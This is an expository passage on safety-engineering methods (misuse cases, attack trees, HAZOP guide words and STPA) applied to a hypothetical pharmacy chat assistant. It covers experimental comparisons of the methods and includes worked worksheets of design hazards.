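The first case leads to this negative requirement: "A branch shall not hand over morphine ordered through the assistant to anyone whose identity and right to collect it the branch has not checked." The requirement applies to the staff at the counter and doesn't change the software. It also works against a relative who has got past a fingerprint check in the app. The analyst found it by considering what happens after the conversation ends.

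The second gives the requirement "The assistant shall not put a customer who reports signs of a severe allergic reaction in a queue before telling the customer to call an ambulance." Everything in the product worked as its designers intended, but the handover to a pharmacist, which was meant to make the assistant safer, caused the delay. An analyst who looked only for wrong answers would have missed this, because the assistant gave no answer.

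The chain will have to do a few more rounds of analysis. If it applies the new rule to every mention of swelling, people with swollen ankles will get the ambulance message too, and customers may learn to ignore it. Alexander uses the relation "conflicts with" for countermeasures that get in the way of legitimate use.

Calling this customer a misuser is a stretch, though the 2005 definition allows it. The word could lead the chain to the wrong remedy. A team that sees the customer as the problem may add a "not for emergencies" notice and leave the queue as it is.

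### What the experiments found

Several experiments have compared misuse cases with other ways of finding threats. In 2009 Opdahl and Sindre compared them with attack trees in an experiment with students. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into smaller steps, joined by OR if any one is enough and by AND if the attacker needs them all. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that attack trees did better.

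Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. Attack trees again helped people find more threats, while misuse cases tended to help them find threats from earlier stages of development. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the difference in one of the two comparisons was not statistically significant. Still, Opdahl and Sindre invented misuse cases and worked on both studies, so they had no obvious reason to favour attack trees.

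Misuse cases have done better on safety hazards. In 2007 Stålhane and Sindre gave 42 third-year software engineering students one use case from a commercial electronic patient record system. Some students looked for failures with misuse cases and others with FMEA, which examines a system part by part. On average, the misuse case group found more failures related to users. They also rated their method easier to use and were more willing to use it again.

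The later experiments varied how the system was presented. In 2008, participants found more hazards with written misuse cases than with diagrams. In 2010, written use cases were better for finding hazards in operating a system, such as operator errors. Sequence diagrams, which show the messages between a system's parts, were better for finding hazards inside it. Stålhane and Sindre (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, asked non-experts to study a simple control system. A diagram of the system was better for finding hazards in peripheral equipment, and written use cases were as good or better for all other hazards. They concluded that how a system is presented can steer analysts towards some hazards and away from others.

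An analyst who works only from the pharmacy assistant's two use cases will probably think about customers and pharmacists, and may overlook an outdated leaflet or a badly set filter. The table of parts is therefore a useful second document.

Evidence from industry is more limited. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), a Norwegian master's thesis, followed one software development team through workshops and interviews as it adopted the method. The team found the method easy to learn and use, and found that it gave good results for the time spent. But the study did not compare the method with another, and Sindre supervised the thesis.

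Students are reasonable participants for some of these questions. If two groups with similar training study the same system for the same time using different methods, a difference in their results probably comes from the methods. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues found that students, as a group, could match security experts on a familiar system with clear limits, although the students favoured preventing attacks over responding to them.

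The results do not always carry over from one study to another. In *Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns*, 40 undergraduates improved the design of a simple tsunami alert system. Those who used patterns, which are worked-out solutions to recurring problems, scored 3.0 out of 5 for dealing with threats, while those who used more general design tactics scored 1.9. In earlier tests with professionals, tactics had done better than patterns.

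Results can differ even between similar groups of students. Labunets compared a visual and a textual method on the same smart electricity grid. The visual method was better at finding threats when 28 master's students worked in 15 groups, but when 29 worked alone, the textual method was better once she accounted for the quality of the results.

For the pharmacy assistant, the students' lack of domain knowledge is the larger problem. A student can imagine a stolen phone, but is unlikely to know how a branch checks who is collecting morphine. Small systems also make a method look better than it is. Researchers can pool the hazards participants find in a simple control system and expect the list to level off. With a chat assistant, each new participant could keep adding hazards, so a higher count is a weaker guide to how much the method has missed.

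### Identical words, different purposes

A customer asks the assistant, "Can I crush my mother's sleeping tablets into her food?" Many carers need to know this because the person they look after has trouble swallowing. But the customer could also be a son who wants his mother asleep while he goes through her papers.

An analyst can easily write both cases, with Carer as the actor in one and Malicious Relative in the other, as McDermott and Fox separate the Student from the Malicious Student. Finding a countermeasure is harder, because the assistant receives the same words from both people and any rule based on the words alone treats them alike.

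The chain is then left with a calculation about everyone who sends this message. Let p be the share of misusers, b the average benefit of an answer to a legitimate asker, and h the extra harm if a misuser gets one. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − p)b > ph.

If one asker in 10,000 is a misuser, refusing is only worthwhile if the harm from answering a misuser is more than 9,999 times the benefit of answering a legitimate asker. A misuse case helps estimate that harm, but not the proportion of askers who are misusers. The harm includes only what the answer adds, which may be little if a printed leaflet contains the same information.

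A defender of the method can use Røstad's hospital example to show that a misuse case does not commit anyone to blocking the misuse when it occurs. A doctor treating an unconscious patient and a colleague looking up a neighbour use the same override, and Røstad does not expect the software to tell them apart. She keeps the override and adds audits and staff training.

This is a good reply, but audits depend on evidence from elsewhere. The hospital can check later whether the patient was there that night, but the pharmacy can't find out what happened at dinner. Similarly, the party website could tell members from snoopers because only the owner of an email address can open its mailbox. Zhang and colleagues list high-risk user intents and repeated attempts to get round refusals among the ways an application can be misused. A single polite question about tablets doesn't leave the trail that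 repeated attempts do.

Changing the answer can improve the chain. The assistant could explain that crushing some tablets is dangerous and offer to ask the prescriber about a liquid version. This helps the carer and involves a professional, but is of little use to the son. It won't work when the legitimate user and the misuser need exactly the same information.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

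Suppose a customer's former partner still knows her password. He asks the assistant when her next refill is due, which branch it will go to and how late that branch is open. Customers ask these questions every day, and no single answer would worry a reviewer. But from all three he can work out that she will probably be at that branch on Thursday before six.

The definitions cover this quite well. McDermott and Fox's stolen key was harmless until someone used it. Each reply here is likewise harmless on its own, so the abuse case is the whole sequence. However, the assistant's output filter screens one reply at a time, so none of them would trigger it.

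The notation is less helpful because it has no explicit symbol for the AND that would join the three answers in an attack tree. Sindre and Opdahl acknowledge this, though they note that an "includes" arrow or a precondition may imply it, and they think a symbol would be easy to add. Even with such a symbol, searching for dangerous combinations from the bottom up would be impractical. If the assistant gives 1,000 kinds of answer, there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 sets of three.

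The defender would reply that the analyst should start with assets, as the five steps do, by listing "the customer's whereabouts", asking who might want to know them, and working down to the three questions. An attack tree is well suited to that last task, and Røstad treats misuse cases as a starting point for attack trees. The chain could then require a fresh sign-in before giving refill dates, or alert the customer when someone signs in on a new device.

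This works if somebody thinks of a person's whereabouts as something a pharmacy has to protect. A pharmacist who has dealt with a stalking case might, but a software team could easily list only medicines and records. Deciding what to protect is harder still for a general-purpose assistant, because the list has no natural end. The misuser can also get some of the information elsewhere, such as the opening hours on the shop door, and the chain can only withhold what its own assistant has access to.

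### Harm without a misuser

Some harms involve no misuser, even an inadvertent one. For example, a customer on warfarin can follow the use case exactly, asking about ibuprofen, reading the whole answer and acting on it, and still be harmed because the model left out the warning about taking the two drugs together.

Many conversations can together cause harm even when the assistant answers each one correctly. For example, during a shortage of asthma inhalers, thousands of customers ask whether they should order now. The assistant correctly tells each of them that a refill is due and that ordering today is sensible. Customers with half an inhaler left at home take the remaining stock, and those who run out the following week get nothing.

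The obvious defence of misuse cases here is that the analyst can treat the shortage as a hostile agent, as Alexander does with the weather, and ask what it would do next to leave customers without inhalers. A pharmacist who has lived through a shortage will soon think of people stocking up, and the chain can then limit orders or reserve stock for customers who have run out. The metaphor is useful here because the pharmacist knows how shortages develop.

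Misuse cases are much less useful for the missing warning. The analyst can draw a Forgetful Model as an actor, but nobody at the chain knows why this model omits the warning, whereas everyone knows that ice makes cars skid. The black oval would be labelled "omits the warning", which repeats O4 from the obstacle analysis and adds only the actor.

The defender could also leave out the misuser. Alexander describes a method by Karen Allenby and Tim Kelly for aircraft engines that involves no hostile agents. The analyst tabulates how each function of the system could fail, with the causes, effects and possible remedies. Alexander would call these misuse cases too, or "failure cases". That extension seems fair, and the table could include the step where the model drafts an answer. The analyst would still have to think of the failures, and Alexander criticizes FMEA because analysts do no work on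 failures they haven't imagined.

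## HAZOP guide words applied to text output

HAZOP's guide words are meant to help people think of failures they have not yet imagined. Someone who hears "reverse flow" can look for anything that might send liquid backwards through a pipe, even if they have never seen it happen. The method also works on text, but only for some attributes, which the team has to choose carefully.

### The procedure

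ICI had several ways of reviewing its plants before it developed HAZOP. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, a page of safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, the company concluded that the quality of these reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. It asked its specialists in method study, the analysis of how people carry out a job, to devise a more formal technique.

The current international standard, IEC 61882, is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). In outline, the team does the following:

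1. Divide the design into parts, or nodes, small enough to have a clear purpose.
2. State the design intent of each node, meaning what its designers want it to do.
3. Choose the attributes that matter, such as flow or temperature.
4. Combine each guide word with each attribute to suggest deviations, which are departures from the design intent. Skip any combination that makes no sense.
5. Look for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for safeguards that already exist.
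6. Record the results and any action that someone has to take.

The first edition of the standard, IEC (2001), recommends a team of about four to seven people, with a leader who is not closely involved in the design. A designer explains how a deviation could occur, and a user explains what effect it would have in practice. For the pharmacy assistant, the designer could be an engineer and the user a branch pharmacist.

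ASEMS gives an example that uses the same sort of equipment as a chemical plant. A tanker pumps fuel into another ship at 500 litres a minute, and the node consists of the hose, the pump, a filter and some valves. One deviation is "no flow", which can happen when someone has left the pump's inlet valve closed. The pump then runs dry, which could damage it, leak fuel into the sea and perhaps start a fire. The existing safeguards are the operator's training and a stop button, and the worksheet recommends a device that switches the pump off automatically. Another deviation is "reverse flow", which can happen when the operator disconnects the hose and fuel siphons back out. The operator should close a valve first, but the worksheet also recommends a non-return valve in case they don't.

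### The eleven guide words

IEC lists seven basic guide words and four for time and sequence. The examples below are adapted from the first edition, which has separate interpretations for the process industry and for programmable electronics.

| Guide word | Meaning | In a chemical plant | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intent is achieved | No flow | No data passes |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature | Data passes too fast |
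| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower temperature | Data passes too slowly |
| AS WELL AS | Something extra is present | Impurities in the liquid | A spurious signal |
| PART OF | Something is missing | Only part of a liquid transfer takes place | Incomplete data |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Liquid flows backwards | "Normally not relevant" |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Transfer of the wrong material | Incorrect data |
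| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Cooling starts too soon | A signal arrives too soon |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Cooling starts too late | A signal arrives too late |
| BEFORE | Too soon in a sequence | Heating before mixing | A signal arrives ahead of its turn |
| AFTER | Too late in a sequence | Mixing after heating | A signal arrives after its turn |

The last four are easy to confuse. If a kettle boils at six o'clock and its owner wanted tea at seven, it boils EARLY. If the owner switches it on and then fills it, the heating comes BEFORE the filling, whatever the time is.

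A team can add its own guide words, but only before the examination starts. IEC warns that a guide word can be too specific, which limits discussion, or too general, which leaves it unfocused.

### Robots and learning systems

Attributes are harder to choose for software than for a pipe. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, takes them from diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation that many software developers already use. The attributes of a use case, for instance, are the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A table gives a general interpretation of each guide word for each attribute. Guiochet also replaced the team meetings with a single trained analyst, whose results the experts checked afterwards.

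One of the three robots he describes is a motorised walking frame that helps elderly patients to stand up. The battery must have enough charge before the robot does this. NO gives "the charge is too low but the robot starts anyway", so it could stop halfway and the patient could fall. OTHER THAN gives "the charge is sufficient but the robot judges that it is not", so the robot refuses to start and the patient is merely confused. The first deviation led to a recommendation to calculate the maximum power consumption in advance.

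The other two robots work alongside people in factories. The counts below combine deviations from use cases with deviations from sequence diagrams of the messages between people and the robot.

| | First factory robot | Walking frame | Second factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations given an interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
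| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

The second factory robot had the most deviations and the most hazards, but the analyst found an interpretation for only 6% of its deviations, compared with 45% for the first. Each project had a different analyst as well as a different robot, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. The number of deviations is a poor guide to the number of hazards, because many deviations lead to the same hazard. For example, a fall caused by the walking frame came up 98 times, counting a further analysis of the robot's operating modes.

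Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. For the walking frame, the method found all six hazards that a less detailed workshop had found, and ten more. One of these was that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is a good result, though the laboratory that developed the method also trained the analysts and did the comparison.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extended HAZOP to systems with machine learning components. Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image recognition model to find its dock. They divided the analysis into three levels: the whole vehicle, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. The example has 11 nodes, including the collection and labelling of training data. They also added five guide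 words: WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED (an attacker has altered the data) and INCAPABLE (some data cannot be labelled).

The extra levels help explain failures that look the same from outside. If the vehicle does not recognise its dock, the cause could be a broken camera, a person who mislabelled the training images or an unsuitable setting inside the model. But some of the new rows are not very informative. For example, "wrong extracting" leads to "wrong outputs". PERTURBED is more useful than WRONG because it suggests a particular kind of cause, and so a particular defence, such as checking where the training data came from.

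The pharmacy chain could use only the top level, because it rents its model and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. It also has to analyse text, whereas a robot's output is mostly movement, which has a direction, a speed and a force.

### A worksheet for the pharmacy assistant

Most of the rows below concern step 5 of the use case for answering a question, where the model drafts the answer. The rows on the leaflet and the record concern step 4, where the client fetches them. The design intent is to answer the customer's question from the current leaflet, including any dose and any warning that applies to this customer. The last column marks whether a designer can learn something from the row.

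| Guide word and attribute | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO warning | The answer omits a warning that applies | The model leaves it out | Serious bleeding | A program adds warnings based on the record | Slightly |
| MORE dose | The dose is above the leaflet's | The model mixes up two tablet strengths | Overdose | A program compares every dose with the leaflet | Yes |
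| LESS dose | The dose is below the leaflet's | The same mix-up | The treatment does not work | The same comparison | Slightly |
| PART OF dose | "Take two paracetamol when the pain returns", with no daily maximum | The model shortens the leaflet | Liver damage | The dose and its maximum are a single item that the model must copy whole | Yes |
| AS WELL AS side effects | The answer adds a side effect that is not in the leaflet | The model invents it | The customer stops taking a medicine they need | The output filter blocks side effects that are not in the leaflet | Yes |
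| REVERSE instruction | "Do not stop suddenly" becomes "you can stop at any time" | The model loses the "not" while rewording | Dangerous withdrawal effects | The assistant quotes such instructions word for word | Yes |
| OTHER THAN text | The answer contains some other text | Anything | Anything from nothing to death | None in particular | No |
| MORE tone | None | None | None | None | No |
| EARLY reply | The reply arrives sooner than expected | Few customers are online | None | None needed | No |
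| LATE leaflet | The answer repeats guidance that the regulator has withdrawn | The chain updates its leaflets once a month | The customer follows unsafe advice | The client checks every day for withdrawn leaflets | Yes |
| BEFORE record | The model drafts the answer before the record arrives | The record system is slow | The answer ignores an allergy | The client waits for the record | Yes |
| AFTER warning | The warning comes long after the dose | The answer is too long | The customer stops reading before the warning | Warnings go at the top | Yes |

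Seven of the twelve rows are useful, more than one might expect from a method designed for chemical plants. In each, the guide word turns "the answer is bad" into a problem an engineer could check for or prevent. In the PART OF row, for example, "Take two paracetamol when the pain returns" is accurate but incomplete, so someone who looked only for false statements would probably accept it.

The AFTER row describes the buried warning, which obstacles O1 to O4 do not cover. AFTER concerns order, so it leads to a customer who reads the dose and stops before the warning.

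Some guide words are also more useful for text output than they were for robots. In the first factory study, Guiochet's analyst applied AS WELL AS to the contents of 71 messages and could interpret only two of the results. One likely reason is that a robot's messages have fixed fields, which leave little room for anything extra. A language model can add a sentence anywhere, and the addition may sound as confident as the rest of the answer.

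REVERSE applies to text output because an instruction has a logical opposite, which a model can produce by omitting a single "not". IEC's first edition treats the guide word as normally irrelevant to programmable electronics, which is reasonable for data signals because they usually have no logical opposite. A study leader who copied the standard's software column would therefore have removed REVERSE before the meeting.

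Two rows add only a little. NO warning repeats a finding from the obstacle analysis, and LESS dose leads to the same check as MORE dose. The other three add nothing. EARLY reply makes sense but does no harm, MORE tone is meaningless, and OTHER THAN could mean too many things to be useful.

### Attributes without a scale

It is easier to see what is wrong with the last two by going back to the pipe. Let q be the flow and q₀ the intended flow, which is above zero. Every possible flow then fits exactly one description:

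- q < 0 is REVERSE.
- q = 0 is NO.
- 0 < q < q₀ is LESS.
- q = q₀ is the design intent.
- q > q₀ is MORE.

Because flow rates lie on a line, four guide words cover every possible deviation in the rate of flow at any one moment. The team can still overlook a deviation's cause or consequence.

Texts cannot be ordered along a single scale. Let T be the set of all possible answers to a question and A the set of acceptable ones. Applied to the whole text, OTHER THAN gives T \ A, the set of unacceptable answers. This also covers everything, but it does not distinguish between a wrong dose, an insult and an irrelevant recipe. O4, the catch-all obstacle that completed the earlier list, has the same weakness.

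Truth can be scored on a scale, but the score is not very helpful because it doesn't reflect how serious an error is. If an answer about a medicine makes 20 claims and 19 are true, it could be scored at 95% whether the false claim is the year the medicine went on sale or the maximum dose. The guide word MORE is not useful either, because an answer that is truer than its designers intended is not a problem.

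Tone has the opposite problem, because the word could refer to any of several scales, such as how formal, friendly or alarming an answer is. If the team replaces "tone" with "alarm", MORE describes an answer about warfarin so frightening that the customer stops taking the drug and has a stroke. LESS describes a remark about bleeding so casual that the customer ignores the symptoms. Both hazards are worth a designer's time, but they were hard to see in the original "tone" row, which made no sense.

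The team can apply MORE and LESS to how alarming an answer is, even though nobody can measure alarm as a meter measures flow. IEC allows attributes to be qualitative, and these guide words need only an order. Two pharmacists could disagree about whether an answer is too alarming, which matters a lot for testing but less for finding hazards, because the team can discuss an overly alarming answer without agreeing on where the limit is. Other ordered attributes of text include its length, how certain it sounds and how many lines come before the first warning.

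Another way to get a scale is to count errors over many answers. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine HAZOP with fault trees, which show how smaller failures lead to a larger one. They use the result to set requirements for image recognition and similar components, stated as the probability of misclassifying a random input. This gives MORE a clear meaning, such as "more than one error in 10,000". For the pharmacy assistant, however, someone must first decide which answers count as errors, a decision the worksheet was supposed to help with.

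Analysts can also make OTHER THAN useful by applying it to something with a limited number of alternatives. In the first factory study, the analyst applied it 95 times to the conditions of use cases and could interpret all 95 results. A condition is either true or false, so it has only one alternative. The pharmacy chain has a few thousand leaflets at most, so an analyst could reasonably work through "other than the right leaflet". A pharmacist would quickly think of medicines with similar names, such as prednisolone, a steroid, and propranolol, a heart medicine. The client could then compare the name on the leaflet with the name on the customer's record.

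This doesn't work for the draft itself, because the chain has no list of the things a model might write instead. The team can divide the draft into doses, warnings, side effects and instructions, as in the worksheet, and consider how each could fail. But anything it leaves out stays under OTHER THAN. If nobody lists "advice about other people's medicines" as an attribute, applying the guide words won't lead the team to it.

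### How many deviations there are

The whole use case is larger than the worksheet. After the customer types a question, there are six more steps, which could serve as nodes. If each has five attributes, the number of combinations for one exchange is

6 nodes × 5 attributes × 11 guide words = 330.

At five minutes each, 330 deviations take 27.5 hours, which is too long for one meeting but manageable over a project. One of Guiochet's analysts considered more than seven times as many in less than half a month, though without a team to consult at each step. Many of the combinations will also produce no meaningful deviation, and the leader can remove some of them in advance.

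However, 330 is the number of boxes, not failures, and a single box marked OTHER THAN can cover nearly every possible answer. A team that fills in every box can truthfully report that it examined all 330 deviations, which could give the chain too much confidence in the result.

The count also assumes that exchanges are independent. In a real conversation, the prompt includes earlier messages, so the answer to the tenth question may depend on the first. Examining each of ten exchanges separately would give 3,300 combinations, most of them repeats.

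A better solution is to make the conversation history a seventh node. This adds only 55 combinations, for a total of 385, and some are useful. PART OF, for instance, gives "the prompt contains only part of the history". The client might drop the oldest messages to save space, including the one where the customer mentioned taking warfarin supplied by the hospital. An engineer can preserve this information by storing a separate list of any medicines the customer mentions.

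The seventh node helps when the history is lost or garbled, but it is less helpful when two small deviations in different exchanges combine. Suppose the assistant tells a customer to take two ibuprofen tablets but doesn't specify 200 mg tablets. The customer has 200 mg tablets at home, so the omission does no harm. Five messages later, the assistant adds an unrequested remark that the 400 mg tablets are better value. The customer buys them and takes two, which is double the intended dose. The omission is a PART OF deviation and the remark is an AS WELL AS deviation, and neither looks serious alone.

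To find such cases exhaustively, the team would have to examine every pair of deviations from two different exchanges. If each exchange has 330 possible deviations, two exchanges have 330 × 330 = 108,900 such pairs. Ten exchanges contain 45 pairs of exchanges, so there are 4,900,500 pairs of deviations. At five minutes per pair, one team working 40 hours a week would need nearly 200 years.

### What the guide words leave to the team

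HAZOP is known to handle combinations poorly. ASEMS notes that the method focuses on single failures, and IEC's first edition explains that it examines the parts of a system one by one, although some serious hazards involve several parts. Both recommend fault trees for such cases. A fault tree would suit the ibuprofen example, but only after someone had thought of the double dose. The analyst could then start with "the customer takes double the dose" and work down to the two answers.

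IEC also notes that HAZOP considers only what appears in the design description, a limit that matters for a chat assistant. For example, a customer might send a screenshot of a good answer to her sister, who has the same pain but also a stomach ulcer. The use case doesn't include a sister, so the team has no node to which it could apply a guide word.

The best-known criticism is that the results depend on the leader. ICI wanted a method that relied less on the people in the team, but ASEMS still lists dependence on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge as the first disadvantage. Crawley writes that in the 1980s many leaders had only a few days' experience and read out one guide-word combination after another without adding anything to stimulate discussion. Teams became so used to hearing every guide word, even when it was meaningless, that they objected if the leader left one out.

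Crawley's solution is a good facilitator, who encourages anyone who looks doubtful to speak and ends the meeting as soon as the team gets tired. He also favours drawing up a matrix of only the realistic combinations before the meeting. This would remove "more tone" and save the pharmacist some time. But whoever draws up the matrix decides what is realistic before the experts have spoken, and a sensible engineer could wrongly exclude REVERSE for text. For a new kind of product, it would be safer to keep the odd-looking combinations for the first few meetings and then remove them if they have produced nothing.

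Defenders of HAZOP can answer much of this by pointing out that guide words are meant to prompt a team, not to classify failures. IEC describes their role as stimulating imaginative thinking. Guiochet similarly writes that it doesn't matter which guide word led to a hazard, as long as somebody finds it. On this view, a few empty rows are acceptable, and the team need not worry about whether a missing maximum dose belongs under PART OF or NO.

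Crawley gives an example of a guide word leading to a discovery. A water tank on an offshore platform had collapsed, and investigators had tested and rejected several explanations. They then carried out a HAZOP on the drawings. After one guide word, a team member slowly worked out that the slope of a vent pipe could trap water at one end, which could create a vacuum and make the tank collapse. The guide word made someone who understood vents look again at a slope the drawings already showed, even though the word itself contained no information about vents.

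The example is limited because the team already knew the tank had collapsed. Crawley himself thinks an ordinary HAZOP would probably not have found the problem beforehand.

The reply is convincing about empty and overlapping rows, which waste time but do little damage. It also means giving up some of the stronger claims for the method. ASEMS says that guide words ensure complete coverage of all problems, whereas IEC says only that they maximise the chances of it, and that no study can guarantee to find every hazard. If guide words are prompts, IEC must be right, because what a prompt produces depends on who hears it. A pharmacist who hears "part of the dose" will think of the missing maximum, while an engineer may think of an answer cut off in the middle of a number by a length limit. Both are real hazards, and a team with only one of these people could easily miss the other hazard.

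This is also a reason to be careful about using a single analyst, as Guiochet did. That was sensible for robots because doctors and engineers had already put much of their knowledge into the diagrams. The pharmacy assistant's use case contains the words "the model drafts an answer" but not what a pharmacist knows about dangerous answers, so the chain would probably gain more from adding a second pharmacist than from adding a twelfth guide word.

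The chain would also have to repeat part of the study whenever its supplier updates the model. IEC's first edition recommends holding a HAZOP just before the design is frozen and assessing any later changes, but a rented model may never be frozen for long. The team can save some work by checking which safeguards depend on the model. A row needs little attention after an update if an ordinary program compares every dose with the leaflet, but the team has to redo any row where the chain relies on the model to include a warning.

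## STPA and unsafe control actions

A HAZOP team examines a design one part at a time, so it can miss hazards that arise when several parts act together. STPA starts with how the parts affect each other. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands in the system, then asks when each command would be dangerous. The list of dangerous circumstances can be very thorough for a command with a few fixed fields, such as the pharmacy assistant's "place order", but free-text replies are much harder to cover.

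### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's premise is that accidents come from inadequate control, and that a broken part is only one possible cause of it. Leveson and Thomas describe an accident in which no part failed and the pilot followed instructions. In a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

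Older methods divide a system into parts, study each part separately and combine the results. This works for weight, because an object weighs the same as its pieces combined, but it works less well for safety. In 2013, two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although their manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had fans and valves to clear the smoke, but the battery malfunction also cut off their power. An engineer testing the smoke system alone might have found nothing wrong with it.

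STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which represents the state of the process. For example, a thermostat controls a heater, and its process model is the latest temperature reading. If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the reading will be too high and the room will stay cold, even though every part works.

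The controller can also be a person. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted well in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops. The simulator did not, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The university could have bought stronger pedals, but Leveson and Thomas think it is better to change the software so that pilots feel the dip.

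### Losses and hazards

The first step of STPA is to list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. For the pharmacy assistant's refill use case, suppose the chain wants to prevent two losses:

- L1: Someone dies or is injured.
- L2: Private medical information reaches someone with no right to it.

The analyst then lists the hazards and links each to a loss:

- H1: The pharmacy supplies medicine that does not match the customer's current prescription (L1).
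- H2: The pharmacy leaves a customer without a medicine the customer needs (L1).
- H3: The pharmacy gives a customer's medicine to someone with no right to it (L1, L2).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. They also say that no hazard should name a part of the system. If H1 were "the model misreads the record", the analyst would have settled on a cause too early and might never consider that the record could be out of date. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazards should define "unsafe".

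The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. H1 becomes "The pharmacy must supply only medicine that matches the customer's current prescription." The inversion is as mechanical as negating a requirement and adds as little information. But STPA starts from the harm, so the analyst can arrive at a constraint that nobody had thought to include in the requirements.

Leveson and Thomas also describe constraints for when a hazard has already occurred. For H1, one such constraint could be "If the pharmacy has supplied the wrong medicine, it must find out and reach the customer before the customer takes it." This constraint is more informative because the refill use case ends when the pharmacist hands over the medicine, and the chain currently has no way to find out about a mistake after that.

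### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Commands go down and feedback goes up. In the refill diagram, the engineer and the customer are side by side at the top, each with an arrow down to the assistant. The branch pharmacist is next to the assistant, and both have arrows down to the dispensing system, which is at the bottom with the customer records.

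| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Switches the assistant on or off | Error reports from the assistant |
| Customer | Asks the assistant for a refill, then confirms or declines it | The order summary and order number |
| Assistant | Places an order with the dispensing system | The customer's record and the order number |
| Branch pharmacist | Approves or rejects the order | The order details |

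The diagram shows the assistant as a single box, although the assistant contains the model, the client and the filters. An analyst can start with a simple diagram and add detail later. An arrow means only that someone can send a command; the pharmacist may still never see the order, and the customer may ignore the summary.

Drawing the diagram can reveal a problem before the analyst has considered any commands. Here, no arrow shows the assistant or the customer being told when the branch pharmacist rejects an order. The customer has an order number and assumes that the medicine is on its way, which could lead to H2. This gap isn't visible in the use case, which describes only what happens when the pharmacist accepts the order.

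Process models are harder to examine in a language model than in simpler software. An aircraft's brake controller may store "the aircraft has landed" as a value that an engineer can look up. The assistant's process model of a prescription depends on its prompt and on what the language model infers from it. An engineer can read the prompt but can't look up the inference as a single stored value.

### Unsafe control actions

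In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. Leveson and Thomas list four types. A command can cause a hazard because the controller does not give it, because the controller does give it, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. The full row for "place order" could look like this:

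| Command | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place order | The assistant places no order when the customer has confirmed a refill and has two days' tablets left (H2) | The assistant places an order when the prescriber has stopped the medicine (H1), or when the person confirming has no right to it (H3) | The assistant places the order after the branch has closed for a long weekend, although the customer confirmed in time (H2), or before the customer has checked the strength (H1) | Not applicable, because an order is a single command |

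The last cell would change if the chain introduced automatic monthly orders. These could continue for months after a prescriber had stopped the medicine.

Each entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. The context must be the actual situation. "The assistant places an order when it wrongly believes that the prescription is current" would be a badly written entry, because the wrong belief is a cause and belongs in the next step.

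An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. The branch pharmacist should catch an order for a medicine that the prescriber has stopped, but in STPA the analyst assumes the worst case, in which the pharmacist is busy and trusts the assistant. This makes the table longer, but it keeps the analyst from dismissing a danger because someone else is supposed to deal with it.

The analyst can invert these entries too. One becomes "The assistant must not place an order for a medicine that the prescriber has stopped." The chain would still have to turn this sentence into a rule a program can enforce.

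### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts work out how each unsafe control action could happen. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's braking system releases and reapplies the brake when a wheel skids, and the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero. The brake controller could then register the aircraft as stopped and fail to brake while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

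Several things could lead the assistant to order a medicine that the prescriber has stopped:

- The prescriber's update reaches the customer's record overnight, and the customer asks for a refill that afternoon.
- The record shows the medicine twice, once as stopped and once as current, and the model uses the wrong entry.
- A hospital doctor stopped the medicine, and the hospital has no way to update the chain's records.
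- The standing instructions tell the assistant to order anything the customer confirms.

These problems need different remedies. The chain could address the first by requesting updates more often, but that wouldn't help in the hospital case. There, the assistant could ask the customer whether any doctor has changed their medicines since the last refill.

In other loss scenarios, the controller gives the right command but something goes wrong afterwards. Suppose the assistant places a correct order, but the dispensing system takes too long to reply. The client software times out and sends the order again, so the customer now has two orders for the same tablets.

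To include attacks, the analyst asks how someone could deliberately cause each scenario. For example, a customer who wants more of a sedative could tell the assistant that the doctor has restarted it. This is a misuse case, but the analyst found it by examining the assistant's information about the prescription rather than by first imagining a particular misuser.

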